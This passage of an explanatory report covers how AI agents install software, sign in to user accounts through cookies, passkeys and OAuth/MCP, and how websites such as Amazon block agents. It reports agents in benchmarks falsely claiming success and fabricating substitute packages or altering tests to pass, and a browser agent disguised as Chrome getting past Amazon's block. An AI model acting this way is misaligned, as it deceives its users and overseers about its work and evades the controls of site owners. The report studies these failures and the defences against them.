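| macOS 27.2 | Normally someone with administrator rights, for all applications at once | The user, for common folders; normally an administrator for Full Disk Access | Some permissions, and which programs may run |
| macOS 27.3 (beta) | Normally someone with administrator rights, for chosen applications or all of them | The user, for specific private folders as well | Some permissions, and which programs may run |
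| Cloud PC | The employer | The employer, or an employee who shares files with it | The whole machine, including its programs and policies |
| Android phone, using Gemini | The user, through screen automation | The user, through the apps that Gemini may operate | On a managed phone, which apps may run |
| iPhone, using an ordinary app | Nobody, for clicking in other apps | The user, by sharing files or photos | On a supervised phone, which apps may run |

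## Can an agent install and configure software?

Suppose an employee asks an agent to combine twelve scanned receipts into one PDF, and the computer has no program that can do it. The agent has to install a PDF editor first. On a personal computer, it can do most of the installation itself, but the owner normally has to approve one step. On a managed computer, the IT department has usually already decided which programs anyone may install.

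### From download to first launch

The installation can stop at any of these steps:

| Step | Personal computer | Managed computer |
|---|---|---|
| Download | The browser may warn about an unfamiliar file | A web filter may block the file |
| Signature check | The user can usually override a failed check | The employer can forbid overrides |
| Elevation | The user approves or enters an administrator's password | The IT department approves, or Windows refuses automatically |
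| Licence agreement | The user decides whether to accept the terms | The employee may have no authority to accept them |
| Licence key | The user buys it or finds it in an old email | The IT department usually holds it |
| First sign-in | The user's account with the software company | The employee's work account |

A digital signature shows who published a program and that nobody has changed it since. Windows may show a warning if a program is unsigned or little known, but the warning appears on the normal desktop, where an agent can usually click through it. macOS also checks whether Apple has scanned the program for malware. If the check fails, the user has to go to the Privacy & Security settings, choose to open the program anyway and confirm with a password.

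An agent can accept a licence agreement with one click, but doing so may commit the company to a contract. Some programs are free only for personal use, so an agent that installs the free edition of a PDF editor could put the company in breach of the licence.

### Why an agent can't approve its own installation

Most Windows installers copy files into Program Files, a folder that only administrators can change. Microsoft's *UAC Architecture* explains how User Account Control (UAC), the part of Windows that handles requests for administrator rights, responds when someone opens an installer. The installer normally contains a label indicating that it needs those rights. Windows does not start it with ordinary rights, but passes the request to a system service, which prompts the user for approval. Some older installers have no label, so Windows checks for signs such as the word "setup" in the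 file name.

By default, the prompt appears on the secure desktop, a separate screen that only Windows processes can access, according to Microsoft's *How User Account Control works*. A harness running as an ordinary program can't capture this screen or click Yes on it. If it could, malware could approve its own installation the same way.

A user can move the prompt to the normal desktop, but the agent probably still can't click it. Windows stops programs with lower privileges from sending messages to programs with higher ones, as Microsoft's *User Account Control* explains. The same rule may stop the agent from pressing Next after the employee approves the installer, because the installer's windows then have higher privileges than the agent. One solution is to install the program with a command that opens no windows, so the employee approves once and the rest runs unattended.

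The user could also choose "Never notify", which makes Windows approve every elevation request from an administrator account without asking. But Windows would then approve requests from malware too, and Microsoft advises against this setting.

Configuration can require the same approval. Microsoft's *Understand UAC elevation prompts* lists installing a device driver, opening the firewall settings and scheduling automated tasks among the actions that need elevation.

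Microsoft is also introducing a stricter arrangement, described in its *Administrator protection*, that requires an administrator to confirm each elevation through Windows Hello (a face, fingerprint or PIN). Windows then runs the installer under a hidden account that doesn't share the employee's sign-ins and may be unable to reach network drives. An installer on a shared drive can therefore fail even after the employee has approved it, so Microsoft recommends copying it to the computer first. The feature arrived in a preview update in August 2026 and is off by default, according to Microsoft's *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026).

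macOS has no equivalent separate screen. A box on the normal desktop asks for an administrator's name and password, or a fingerprint. The operating system displays the box, so the installer never receives the password. An agent that knows the password might be able to type it there, if macOS accepts simulated keystrokes in the box, but it can't supply a fingerprint.

### Installing without administrator rights

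Many Mac programs need no installer, and a standard user can keep them in their own home folder. Some Windows programs, such as the code editor Visual Studio Code, have a version that installs in the user's profile. Browser extensions also install in the user's profile, although an employer can block them through the browser's settings.

An agent with a command line may not need the PDF editor. It can download a small Python library into its own folder and use a few lines of code to combine the receipts, if Python is already on the computer and the employer allows the download.

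Developers often install such packages inside a container, which keeps a program and its files separate from the rest of the computer. An agent can have full administrator rights in the container without having them outside. But installing the container software normally requires administrator rights, and a Linux container doesn't help with a claims program that runs only on Windows.

### How often agents succeed

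Tests of desktop agents provide little evidence about installation. Windows Agent Arena, for example, starts from a saved copy of Windows with the applications already installed, as *ANCHOR* (2026) explains. Better evidence comes from software development, where researchers give an agent a project's code and ask it to install everything the project needs. The agents work through the command line on Linux, usually with full rights and without needing licence keys, so the scores reflect their ability but not most of the obstacles in the table above.

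The first results were poor. *EnvBench* (2025) tested 994 projects, and its best method set up 29.47% of those in Java and related languages and 6.69% of those in Python. In *SetupBench* (2025), Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam gave the coding agent OpenHands 93 tasks on a bare Linux system. Depending on the model, OpenHands completed 38.9% to 57.4% of the project setups and 20.0% to 53.3% of the database tasks. Some of its changes did not persist, so a person who took over could not use them.

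In November, *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) revisited SetupBench's 54 project setups with a harness that saves the machine's state after each stage. The harness can return to the stage that caused a problem and keep the earlier work. This is useful because an installation can go wrong long before an error appears. In one project, an agent installed the wrong version of a tool without any error, and the project failed only several steps later.

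With GPT-5.4, HerAgent set up 90.7% of the 54 projects at least once in three attempts, but it set up only 25 of them all three times. Single attempts succeeded between 68.5% and 75.9% of the time. An attempt took about 21 minutes and cost roughly 30 cents.

Experience from earlier installations also helps. *SetupX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a searchable record of past errors and fixes. The agent set up 92 of 100 Python projects, compared with 82 without the record and 73 for Claude Code running on the same Qwen model. The result was still 92 with the much more expensive Claude Opus 4.6. SetupX's own AI judges decided which installations passed, and this may have favoured it. *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a similar record and set up 75% of 112 projects in nine programming languages.

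Good models still often failed at harder installations in mid-2026. In *DeployBench*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked agents to install the software behind 51 published experiments on a new virtual machine. Some tasks required graphics drivers or a custom version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. GPT-5.3-Codex completed the most tasks (51.0%) and GPT-5.4-Mini the fewest (7.8%).

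The agent chose to stop in 102 of the 181 failures, and in 60 of those 102 it reported success. One agent declared the installation finished after testing a single library on a toy example, but it had never installed a package that the real experiment needed. An agent could make the same mistake by opening the new PDF editor, seeing a blank window and reporting that the editor works. It should first combine the receipts and check the file.

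Researchers can make this mistake too. EnvBench judges Python projects by checking the code for missing libraries without running it. SetupX found that 90% of projects set up with EnvBench's method passed this check, but only 38% passed a test that tried to load the libraries.

In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said the model can help users "autonomously install and test software", but gave no success rate for installation. The closest figure is from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, where Astra scored 57.9%, Claude Fable 5.1 55.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 37.3%. Terminal-Bench has included installation tasks, and *Terminal Agents* (2026) describes one in which an agent repeatedly rebuilt an image-processing library, but the requested package was still missing at the end. The overall scores also cover many other kinds of work, so they don't show how often installation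 succeeds.

A demonstration can't show that rate either, because viewers don't know how many attempts failed. If a company filmed three HerAgent attempts at each project and published only the best, it would have successful videos for 49 of the 54 projects, even though HerAgent succeeded on all three attempts for fewer than half of them.

### When the agent can't get the software

When a program is missing, an agent may make a fake one. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) built small projects that each required a package the agent could not legitimately obtain. For example, one package was on a server that required credentials, and another was available only inside a company's network. The agent could make the projects' tests pass only by creating a substitute for the package or altering the tests.

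An agent using a Qwen model in the SetupX harness cheated in all 16 runs when it had no rule against substitutes, and in 15 of 24 runs when it had one. In one run, it recalled the rule, then wrote a fake package and called this "the expected environment setup". SetupX and a second harness, Repo2Run, mostly recorded the fakes as successful installations.

Matter then built a simpler agent to test remedies with two models, Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna. Without any remedy, both cheated in all 16 runs. A tool for reporting problems made no difference by itself. When Matter also told the models to stop if a package was unavailable, banned substitutes and made the harness end the run after a report, neither model cheated in any of its 16 runs, and both still completed every installation that was possible. The samples are small, and the remedy worked in Repo2Run only after Matter replaced a prompt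 that heavily emphasized passing the tests.

In an office, the missing package might be a licensed payroll add-in. An agent that couldn't install it might write its own tax calculation and return plausible but wrong figures. An employer can reduce this risk by telling the agent that "I couldn't install it" is an acceptable result. Newer models may also behave better. OpenAI says Astra never tried to get around a refusal from Codex's automatic reviewer in an internal test, even when it had no other way to finish the task.

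### How employers control installation

An employer can set Windows to refuse all elevation requests from standard accounts. Most organisations that give staff such accounts do this to reduce help desk calls, according to an older page of Microsoft's *User Account Control*. The employee sees an "Access denied" message and has nowhere to enter a password. An agent can read and report this error. Employers also restrict installation to keep out malware and unlicensed software, as Microsoft's *Understanding and Configuring User Account Control in Windows Vista* explained.

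Refusing elevation doesn't stop programs that install in the user's profile. An employer can block those by setting the computer to run only programs on an approved list, which typically identifies each one by its publisher's signature, its location or a digital fingerprint of the file. But if the list includes Python, the agent may be able to write and run Python programs that nobody in the IT department has reviewed.

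Many companies offer a catalogue of approved software. The employee clicks Install, and the company's device-management software supplies the administrator rights. An agent could do the same. For a program outside the catalogue, the agent can fill in a request form, but somebody in IT has to consider the price, the security risk and where the program sends company data.

The employer can avoid most of these steps by giving the agent a pre-built machine. The IT department installs the claims program, PDF editor and other tools once, saves a master copy and creates each agent's Cloud PC from it. When the claims program needs an update, IT changes the master copy instead of relying on every agent to install the update correctly. Each machine may still need its own licence.

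### One-time costs and recurring barriers

Routine office work mostly requires installing software only once, because invoice entry, expense claims, customer records and calendars use the same few programs every day. If an IT worker spends two hours preparing a machine that processes 500 invoices a week, the preparation adds about 14 seconds per invoice when spread over the first week, and about 0.3 seconds when spread over a year.

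Installation is a recurring barrier in jobs where the software keeps changing. A data analyst may need new packages for every project, although a container can provide most of them without a new request to IT. IT support staff install software as part of the job, so an agent doing that work would need regular administrator access.

Setting up software is harder for auditors and consultants because each new client may require a different secure file viewer or remote-access program. Their employer has to allow the program on its computers, and the client has to provide an account. If this takes a week, an agent that installs the program in twenty minutes saves little time.

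## How can an agent sign in to a user's accounts?

A payroll clerk wants an agent to enter the month's overtime for 60 employees on the website of an outside payroll company. The clerk's account can do this, but it can also display every salary and change the bank account that each salary goes to. How much of that power the agent gets depends on how it signs in:

| Arrangement | What the agent can reach | Whom the payroll site's log names | How access ends |
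|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses a browser where the clerk is already signed in | Everything the clerk can, plus other sites signed in on that browser | The clerk, on the usual computer | The clerk stops the agent or signs out |
| The clerk takes over to type the password in the agent's browser | Everything the clerk can on the payroll site | The clerk, perhaps on an unfamiliar computer | The clerk signs that browser out |
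| A password manager fills in the password | Everything the clerk can on the payroll site | The clerk | The clerk stops sharing the saved password and signs the browser out |
| The clerk grants an access token | Only what the token covers, such as entering overtime | The clerk and usually the agent's software | The clerk or the payroll company revokes the token |
| The employer gives the agent its own identity | Whatever the employer assigns to it | The agent and, ideally, the person it works for | The employer disables the identity |

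### Using the clerk's own sign-in

When a person signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with every later request so that the person doesn't have to sign in again on each page. An agent working in the same browser is signed in too, so it needs no password and often no security code. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* describes an experimental agent that can work this way, using a live browser to research sites, including ones the user signs in to. Google offers it only through personal accounts, not work or school accounts.

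This arrangement is the easiest to set up, and it gives the agent the most access. The payroll site doesn't restrict the agent to overtime, so the only limits are the clerk's instructions and whatever the harness enforces. It is also unreliable for long jobs, because payroll sites and banks tend to end idle sessions quickly. An agent working overnight may be signed out when nobody is there to help.

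An agent with a separate browser, for example on a Cloud PC, starts without the clerk's cookies. It can open the payroll site's sign-in page and pause while the clerk takes over the mouse and keyboard to type the password. If the harness takes no screenshots during the pause, the password never reaches the model. The payroll site may still ask for extra proof of identity because it doesn't recognize the computer, as Google did when researchers tested agents on Google Drive.

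With a password manager, the agent doesn't have to type the password. The manager stores the clerk's passwords in encrypted form, checks the page's address and fills in the right password, which appears to the model only as a row of dots. This is much safer than writing the password into the agent's instructions, as Schulz and colleagues did for the breast-scan reports. A model that never received the password can't repeat it in an email, and the manager won't offer it on a fake payroll site with a slightly different address. But the manager doesn't limit what the agent can do after signing in, such as changing a bank account.

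As on a work laptop, the agent's actions look the same as the clerk's in the log in these cases. This is a particular problem in payroll, where one person usually enters changes and a second approves them. If the clerk and the manager both let the same agent use their sign-ins, the log shows two people even though the agent did both steps.

### Security codes, passkeys and CAPTCHAs

Many sites require a second factor, which is another proof of identity such as a code from the user's phone. An agent without access to the phone has to wait for the user, and if the code expires first, the agent has to request another. Some sites require a new code before a risky action, such as changing bank account details, so an agent can get stuck halfway through a task even if the user helped it sign in.

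A clerk who spends 30 seconds a day confirming one sign-in will hardly notice the delay, but an agent that signs in to 40 supplier portals every morning would take up 20 minutes of someone's time.

A second factor is useful because a thief who has the password normally doesn't have the phone. An agent on the user's own computer can weaken that separation. Cross reports Google's warning that Gemini can read codes visible on a Mac's screen. Many iPhone owners have their text messages copied to their Mac, so a single program there may be able to reach both the signed-in browser and the codes. Cross adds that a prompt injection in one application could trigger actions in another that Gemini is allowed to use. The clerk would be safer keeping the codes on the phone and not giving the agent access to Messages.

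Passkeys, which are gradually replacing passwords, are harder to share with an agent. When the clerk creates a passkey, their device keeps a secret key and gives the payroll site a matching public key. At each sign-in, the site sends the device a random number. The device requires a fingerprint, face or PIN before it signs the number with the secret key. The site then checks the signature with the public key.

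The clerk can't copy a passkey into the agent's instructions, and the device signs only for the web address that the passkey belongs to. An agent in the cloud therefore needs the clerk to complete the sign-in, as does an agent on the clerk's own laptop if the laptop asks for a fingerprint. After sign-in, the passkey doesn't restrict what the agent can do in that session.

A CAPTCHA checks whether a visitor is human, so the clerk's agent gets the same puzzle as a spam program, even though the clerk has authorised it. If the agent passes the puzzle to its user, as OpenAI's first agent did, it can continue once the user solves it. Some sites forbid agents altogether.

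### How a token replaces the password

The clerk can avoid sharing a sign-in if the payroll company supports OAuth, the usual standard for giving one program limited access to an account in another. Most people have met it as a page asking whether a new app may see their calendar. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how connectors use OAuth over the internet. In *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, Dissanayaka (2026) follows the exchange for an assistant that has to fetch a presentation from a company's file store. For a payroll connector, it would go like this:

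1. The harness sends the connector a request without a token. The connector refuses and replies with the address of a document about itself.
2. The document names an authorization server, which is the service that issues tokens for the connector. The harness looks up how to contact it.
3. The harness identifies itself, usually by giving a web address where its developer has published a description of the program.
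4. The harness opens the clerk's browser at the authorization server. Its request names the payroll connector and the permissions it wants, called scopes, such as "read employee names" and "enter overtime". The harness also invents a random secret and sends a hash of it, a scrambled version that nobody can turn back into the original.
5. The clerk signs in to the authorization server, with a password, code or passkey as usual, and approves the request.
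6. The authorization server sends a one-time code back to the harness through the browser. The harness checks that the reply came from the right server, then exchanges the code and its original secret for an access token. A thief who intercepted the code couldn't use it without the secret.
7. The harness attaches the token to every request. Each time, the connector checks that the token was issued for this connector, is still valid and covers the action.

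The harness never sees the clerk's password. The agent can enter overtime but not change a bank account. If it tries to change one, the connector rejects the request with an error that includes the missing scope, or permission. The harness can then send the clerk back to the approval page to ask for that permission.

The token is valid only at the payroll connector. If the connector needs information from another service, such as a tax database, it must get its own token for that service and may not pass on the clerk's. If the clerk's token worked elsewhere, a dishonest connector could use it to open the clerk's other accounts.

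MCP tightened these rules in July 2026. For example, the harness must now check which server sent the approval whenever the reply includes that information. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) counts six such changes and notes that all of them rely on methods companies have used for years. That should make adoption easier, because a payroll company that already lets accounting software connect through OAuth has much of what it needs for agents.

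Access tokens usually expire quickly. For a job that runs for days or recurs every month, the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the harness can exchange for new access tokens without involving the clerk. The MCP rules don't require the server to issue one. A refresh token is convenient for monthly overtime, but it can leave an agent with access long after the clerk has forgotten granting it.

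OAuth solves only part of the clerk's problem. The payroll company decides how precise the scopes are, and an agent with permission to enter overtime can enter 45 hours instead of 4.5, so a person or a program still has to check the figures. Dissanayaka also notes that OAuth records the user's consent once, while the agent may make hundreds of requests afterwards in ways the user never imagined.

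A connector's token also doesn't normally sign a browser in to the website. If the payroll company offers no connector, or its connector doesn't cover overtime, an agent that works through the screen still needs the clerk's sign-in.

Some connectors don't use OAuth, because authorization is optional in MCP. A connector that runs on the user's own computer and exchanges text directly with the harness is supposed to take its credentials from its environment, which in practice often means a settings file. If the clerk pastes in a key with full access to the payroll account, the protection of narrow scopes is lost.

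### When the employer approves the connection

Each employee who uses a dozen connectors has to go through a dozen approval pages. Carleton (2026) calls these repeated consent prompts one of the biggest difficulties companies have with connectors (*Enterprise-Managed Authorization*). An extension to MCP lets the employer approve connectors centrally, and it became stable on June 18, 2026. Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta, which sells sign-in systems to companies, are among those adopting it.

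The extension, Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, relies on the employer's identity provider, the service through which staff sign in to all their work applications. The clerk signs in to the agent's application with a work account. The harness requests a signed statement about the clerk from the identity provider, addressed to the payroll connector's authorization server. The provider first checks the employer's policy, which might allow the connector only for payroll staff. If the clerk qualifies, the provider issues the statement and the harness exchanges it for an ordinary access token.

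The clerk sees no approval page. According to Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*, an administrator authorises a connector once, and employees find it ready when they first open Claude. Okta (2026) promotes a similar arrangement called Cross App Access, which it said in June had more than 25 early adopters. Atlassian, which makes project-management software, explains that Cross App Access uses the same kind of signed statement, and that the company receiving the statement still controls its own access tokens. The payroll company could therefore accept the employer's statement of who the clerk is and still refuse to let any agent change bank accounts.

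When the clerk leaves, the IT department can cut off every connector at the identity provider. According to the MCP documentation, this takes effect immediately, but a token the payroll company has already issued may keep working until it expires unless that company checks again. Employers therefore have good reason to ask for short-lived tokens.

Skipping the approval page is convenient, but the page is also where people learn what they are agreeing to. A clerk who never sees one may not know that the agent can open the payroll system, and so may not think to watch what it does there.

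### When one agent passes work to another

Suppose the clerk's agent asks a specialist tax agent, run by another company, to work out the deductions on the overtime. The tax agent needs to read some salaries, and none of the simple ways to give it access works well.

The first agent could hand over its token, but the payroll company's log would record the tax agent's actions as the first agent's. The tax agent could ask the clerk for its own token, but the clerk would have to be available whenever one agent needed another agent's help. The tax agent could also sign in under its own identity. The payroll company would know which agent it was, but not that it was working for this clerk or that it needed only the salaries of people who worked overtime.

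A better answer would be a new, narrower token that names the clerk and both agents. An existing OAuth standard for exchanging tokens can record who is acting for whom. The companies involved would still have to agree on who may request an exchange and how the clerk's limits carry over to the next agent. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) reported in May that a request to add this kind of token exchange to MCP was still open, and that every company connecting agents in this way was "currently improvising".

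Withdrawing access is also harder with a chain of agents. If the clerk cancels the first agent's token, the tax agent should lose access too, but this happens only if the payroll company knows that the tax agent's token came from the first agent's.

### An identity of its own

Employers can also list an agent in the company directory alongside their staff. Microsoft's product for this is Entra Agent ID, and Windows can attach an Entra identity to an agent's separate session on a PC. Okta, a competitor, brings agents' connections under the system that already manages employees' sign-ins.

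The IT department might create an identity called "overtime agent", put the payroll manager in charge of it and let it enter hours but not see bank accounts. The payroll log would show which entries the agent made. If the entries looked wrong, IT could disable the agent while the clerk kept working.

This works only if the payroll company accepts the new identity. It might have no suitable role for an agent, charge for each extra user or require every user to register a phone. An employer can change its own directory in an afternoon but may wait months for a supplier to change its website.

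Microsoft recommends giving each agent a permanent identity with a named owner, and granting extra permissions only for as long as a task needs them. For every action, the log should record the agent, its role, what it changed and the person it was working for, if there was one. Microsoft also advises companies to practise shutting an agent off before they need to.

An agent with its own identity may still be using its own permissions, those of the person who made the request, or a mixture. Which permissions it uses matters when people share an agent. If the overtime agent serves both the London and Paris offices and can read the records of both, a London clerk might ask it for a Paris salary that the clerk isn't allowed to see. To prevent this, the payroll system has to check the clerk's permissions as well as the agent's. According to Microsoft, companies often don't settle whose authority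 an agent is using until something goes wrong. The log then shows which tool the agent called but not who authorised the call.

Microsoft describes other mistakes that companies make under pressure to get a project running. In one example, a team gives an agent broad permission to read data because the first task is simple. Later the team wants the agent to fix the errors it finds, and adds permission to make changes without narrowing the original access. In other cases, several agents share one password or key, so the company can't tell from the log which agent did what, and can't cut off one without disrupting the rest. Microsoft gives no figures for how often these mistakes happen, so its account is more useful as a checklist than as a description of the average company.

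### Standards for agent identity

The United States government's standards agency, NIST, is working on these problems but has not yet produced guidance for companies. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents.

Much of the paper consists of questions. It asks whether an agent should keep one identity or get a new one for each task, and how a company can limit an agent to the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. It also asks how to handle work an agent does on someone's behalf, and how to prove afterwards which person authorised an action.

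The paper covers OAuth and MCP along with less familiar standards. One of these, SPIFFE, gives programs identities that they can prove cryptographically, so an agent would not need a password. Another, SCIM, creates and removes accounts across many systems at once. If the payroll company supported SCIM, the employer could deactivate the overtime agent in its own directory, and SCIM would automatically remove the agent's payroll account.

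NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk on November 10. The notice still described the demonstration project as planned. NIST has published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously (NIST, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). The OpenID Foundation, a standards body, also answered a separate NIST request in March (OpenID Foundation, *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security*, 2026). Its answer built on a paper about agent identity that it had published the previous October.

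The NIST project will concentrate on agents inside companies, where the employer can see and control both the agent and the systems it uses. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. An employer could follow the resulting guidance and know exactly what its overtime agent is allowed to do. But that agent is external to the payroll company, which would still need its own way to decide whether to trust it.

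## Can a website or software company refuse an agent its user has authorised?

A website or software company can usually refuse an agent. The payroll clerk can let an agent use their account, but the payroll company runs the website and can block the agent or forbid agents in its customer contracts. In August 2026 a federal appeals court in the United States limited website owners' legal options when it found that an AI company had probably not broken anti-hacking law by helping people shop on Amazon against Amazon's wishes. The ruling left Amazon free to keep blocking the agent and to try other legal claims.

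### Amazon and the Comet browser

Comet is a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, with an optional assistant that can find and buy things for the user. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity predates Comet. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) wrote that an earlier Perplexity service placed orders in November 2024 through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, which could make it hard for customers to return goods. According to Amazon, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies agreed on terms.

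In August 2025 Amazon noticed the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser working in customers' accounts. The browser identified itself to the site as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to label the agent openly, and Perplexity refused. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to the complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19 and Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it within 24 hours. Amazon sued on November 4.

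Some of Amazon's reasons concern security. Kaba cited reports that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection and argued that Amazon can't monitor or restrict a hidden agent. Kaba's commercial objections were that Comet might not pick the best price or delivery method and didn't offer customers the option of adding an item to a delivery already on its way.

Perplexity replied that users' passwords stay on their own devices, and that Amazon cared more about showing people advertisements than about making shopping easier. The charge about advertising is plausible, because sponsored listings are likely to have little effect on an agent that goes straight to the right product. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) puts Amazon's advertising revenue at $68 billion in a year, about a tenth of its total revenue. Amazon also has its own AI shopping tools, as Insurance Journal's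 *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) noted. But the security problem is real whatever Amazon's motives are.

### Who is visiting the website?

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against accessing a computer without authorization, and a similar California law. Amazon had a strong precedent in Facebook's case against Power Ventures, in which the same appeals court held in 2016 that a site can revoke another company's access even if users have shared their passwords with that company. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied this rule to AI agents before.

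On March 9, 2026, the trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts, though she thought it a close question. She ruled that the users' permission was not enough because Amazon had not authorised the access (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) summarises the order). A week later, the appeals court put the order on hold before it took effect.

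The appeal depended on how Comet works. When a user asks it to find a pair of headphones, the process goes like this:

1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers work out the next step, such as opening a product page, and send an instruction back.
4. The assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which contacts Amazon for the next page.

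Perplexity's servers therefore never contact Amazon's directly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, stressed this point in a brief it filed jointly with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and others. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026) explains that only the browser handles the user's password, and that it stores the session cookie on the user's device, as Chrome or Firefox would.

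Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers are hardly passive if they direct every step inside a customer's account. One of the judges, Eric Tung, tested a version of this idea at the June hearing. According to a news report on Stockopedia, he suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers.

On August 4 the court decided that the user, not the assistant, was the visitor. The law punishes "whoever" gains access without authorization, which means a person, and the judges held that the assistant "is a tool, not a person", however advanced. They also noted that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity gain access. When a criminal law is ambiguous, American courts are supposed to choose the reading that favours the defendant. The law firm WSGR explains that this rule applies even in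 a civil case like Amazon's, because the same words define the crime.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are entitled to guard against the "rogue actions" of powerful agents and are best placed to do so (MLex, 2026). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The decision is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and courts outside the western states covered by their court don't have to follow it. The decision also depends on which computer contacts the website. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns that an agent whose maker's servers communicate with the site directly might get a different result. An agent running in the payroll clerk's own browser resembles Comet, but one running in its maker's data centre may not, even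 if it does the same work with the same permission from the clerk.

### What a contract can still forbid

In a footnote, the judges added that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service. Those terms already prohibit using robots and similar tools to gather data, although it is debatable whether an agent buying one pair of headphones is gathering data.

An earlier case shows how much a contract can matter. hiQ Labs collected data from public LinkedIn profiles, and the appeals court found that this probably didn't violate the anti-hacking law. But the trial court later ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. According to Ropes & Gray, the case ended with a judgment for LinkedIn that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

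Amazon seems to be taking the same path. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, which could matter a great deal if the disputed facts concern what Perplexity's servers do. The case is back before the trial court, and the August ruling did not settle any of the contract questions.

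Users can also face contract claims. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks what legal position Perplexity's customers are in if Perplexity itself is not liable (comments appearing with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Goldman warns that many people would break a contract by accident if they had to study one before using an ordinary tool on each website. On the other hand, Amazon made its wishes very clear, and site owners need some legal means of keeping out hostile visitors.

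An employer has more to lose than a shopper. Amazon is unlikely to sue someone for letting Comet buy headphones, and the shopper can go to another store. But if a payroll company closes an employer's account because an agent used it, the employer may be unable to pay its staff on time.

### The block on Muse

A website owner can block an agent without first winning in court. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an assistant that can shop for its users. Amazon asked Meta to exclude Amazon's store, Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking Muse on September 20. Users saw a message saying that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating terms they had accepted.

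*Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency as reasons for the block. Amazon objected that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to capture customers' sign-in details. Meta had said when it launched Muse that these details go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them.

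Amazon compared Muse to a food delivery app, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison works for a service that sells a restaurant's meals to the service's own customers, but it is less convincing for an agent whose user already has an account with the shop and could place the same order by hand.

Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so Meta's computers contact the store. The August ruling may therefore give Meta less protection than it gave Perplexity.

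### How a website recognises an agent

A browser sends its name and version with every request, in a line of text called the user-agent string. Many sites also publish a file listing the automated visitors they don't want. Modern Retail (2025) reported in November that Amazon had added a rule against "ChatGPT-User", the program ChatGPT uses to fetch live information for its users. Such rules depend on programs identifying themselves accurately, and any program can send Chrome's user-agent string.

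Sites therefore look for other signs, such as a connection from a data centre, a long form filled in within half a second or a browser that reports an unusual combination of settings. A site can add up these signs and then show a CAPTCHA, ask for another security code or refuse the request.

An agent in the clerk's own browser is the hardest to detect because it uses the same browser, internet address and session cookie as the clerk. A payroll site that tried to detect it by its behaviour might also flag employees who use a password manager to fill in forms or assistive technology to control the computer.

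Signed identification would let an agent prove who made it. The best-known proposal is Web Bot Auth, which uses the same kind of key pair as a passkey. The agent's maker publishes the public key on its website, and the agent signs each request with the secret one. A spam program calling itself ChatGPT couldn't produce OpenAI's signature. Each signature covers the address of the site the agent is visiting and expires quickly.

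Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began promoting the method in 2025. OpenAI adopted signatures for its ChatGPT agent that year, and a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, took up the design. In October 2025 Amazon's cloud division added Web Bot Auth to a browser it rents out for agents, so that they would face fewer CAPTCHAs on other companies' websites. Soon afterwards, Amazon sued Perplexity over access to Amazon's own store.

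A signature identifies the company behind the agent but doesn't prove that the payroll clerk asked for the work, so the site still needs a sign-in or an access token for that. Signing also makes an agent easier to block. If sites simply block signed agents while disguised ones get through, developers have a good reason not to sign. Sites will probably have to offer something in return for signing, such as fewer CAPTCHA puzzles or a clear list of permitted actions.

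### Limits in business software

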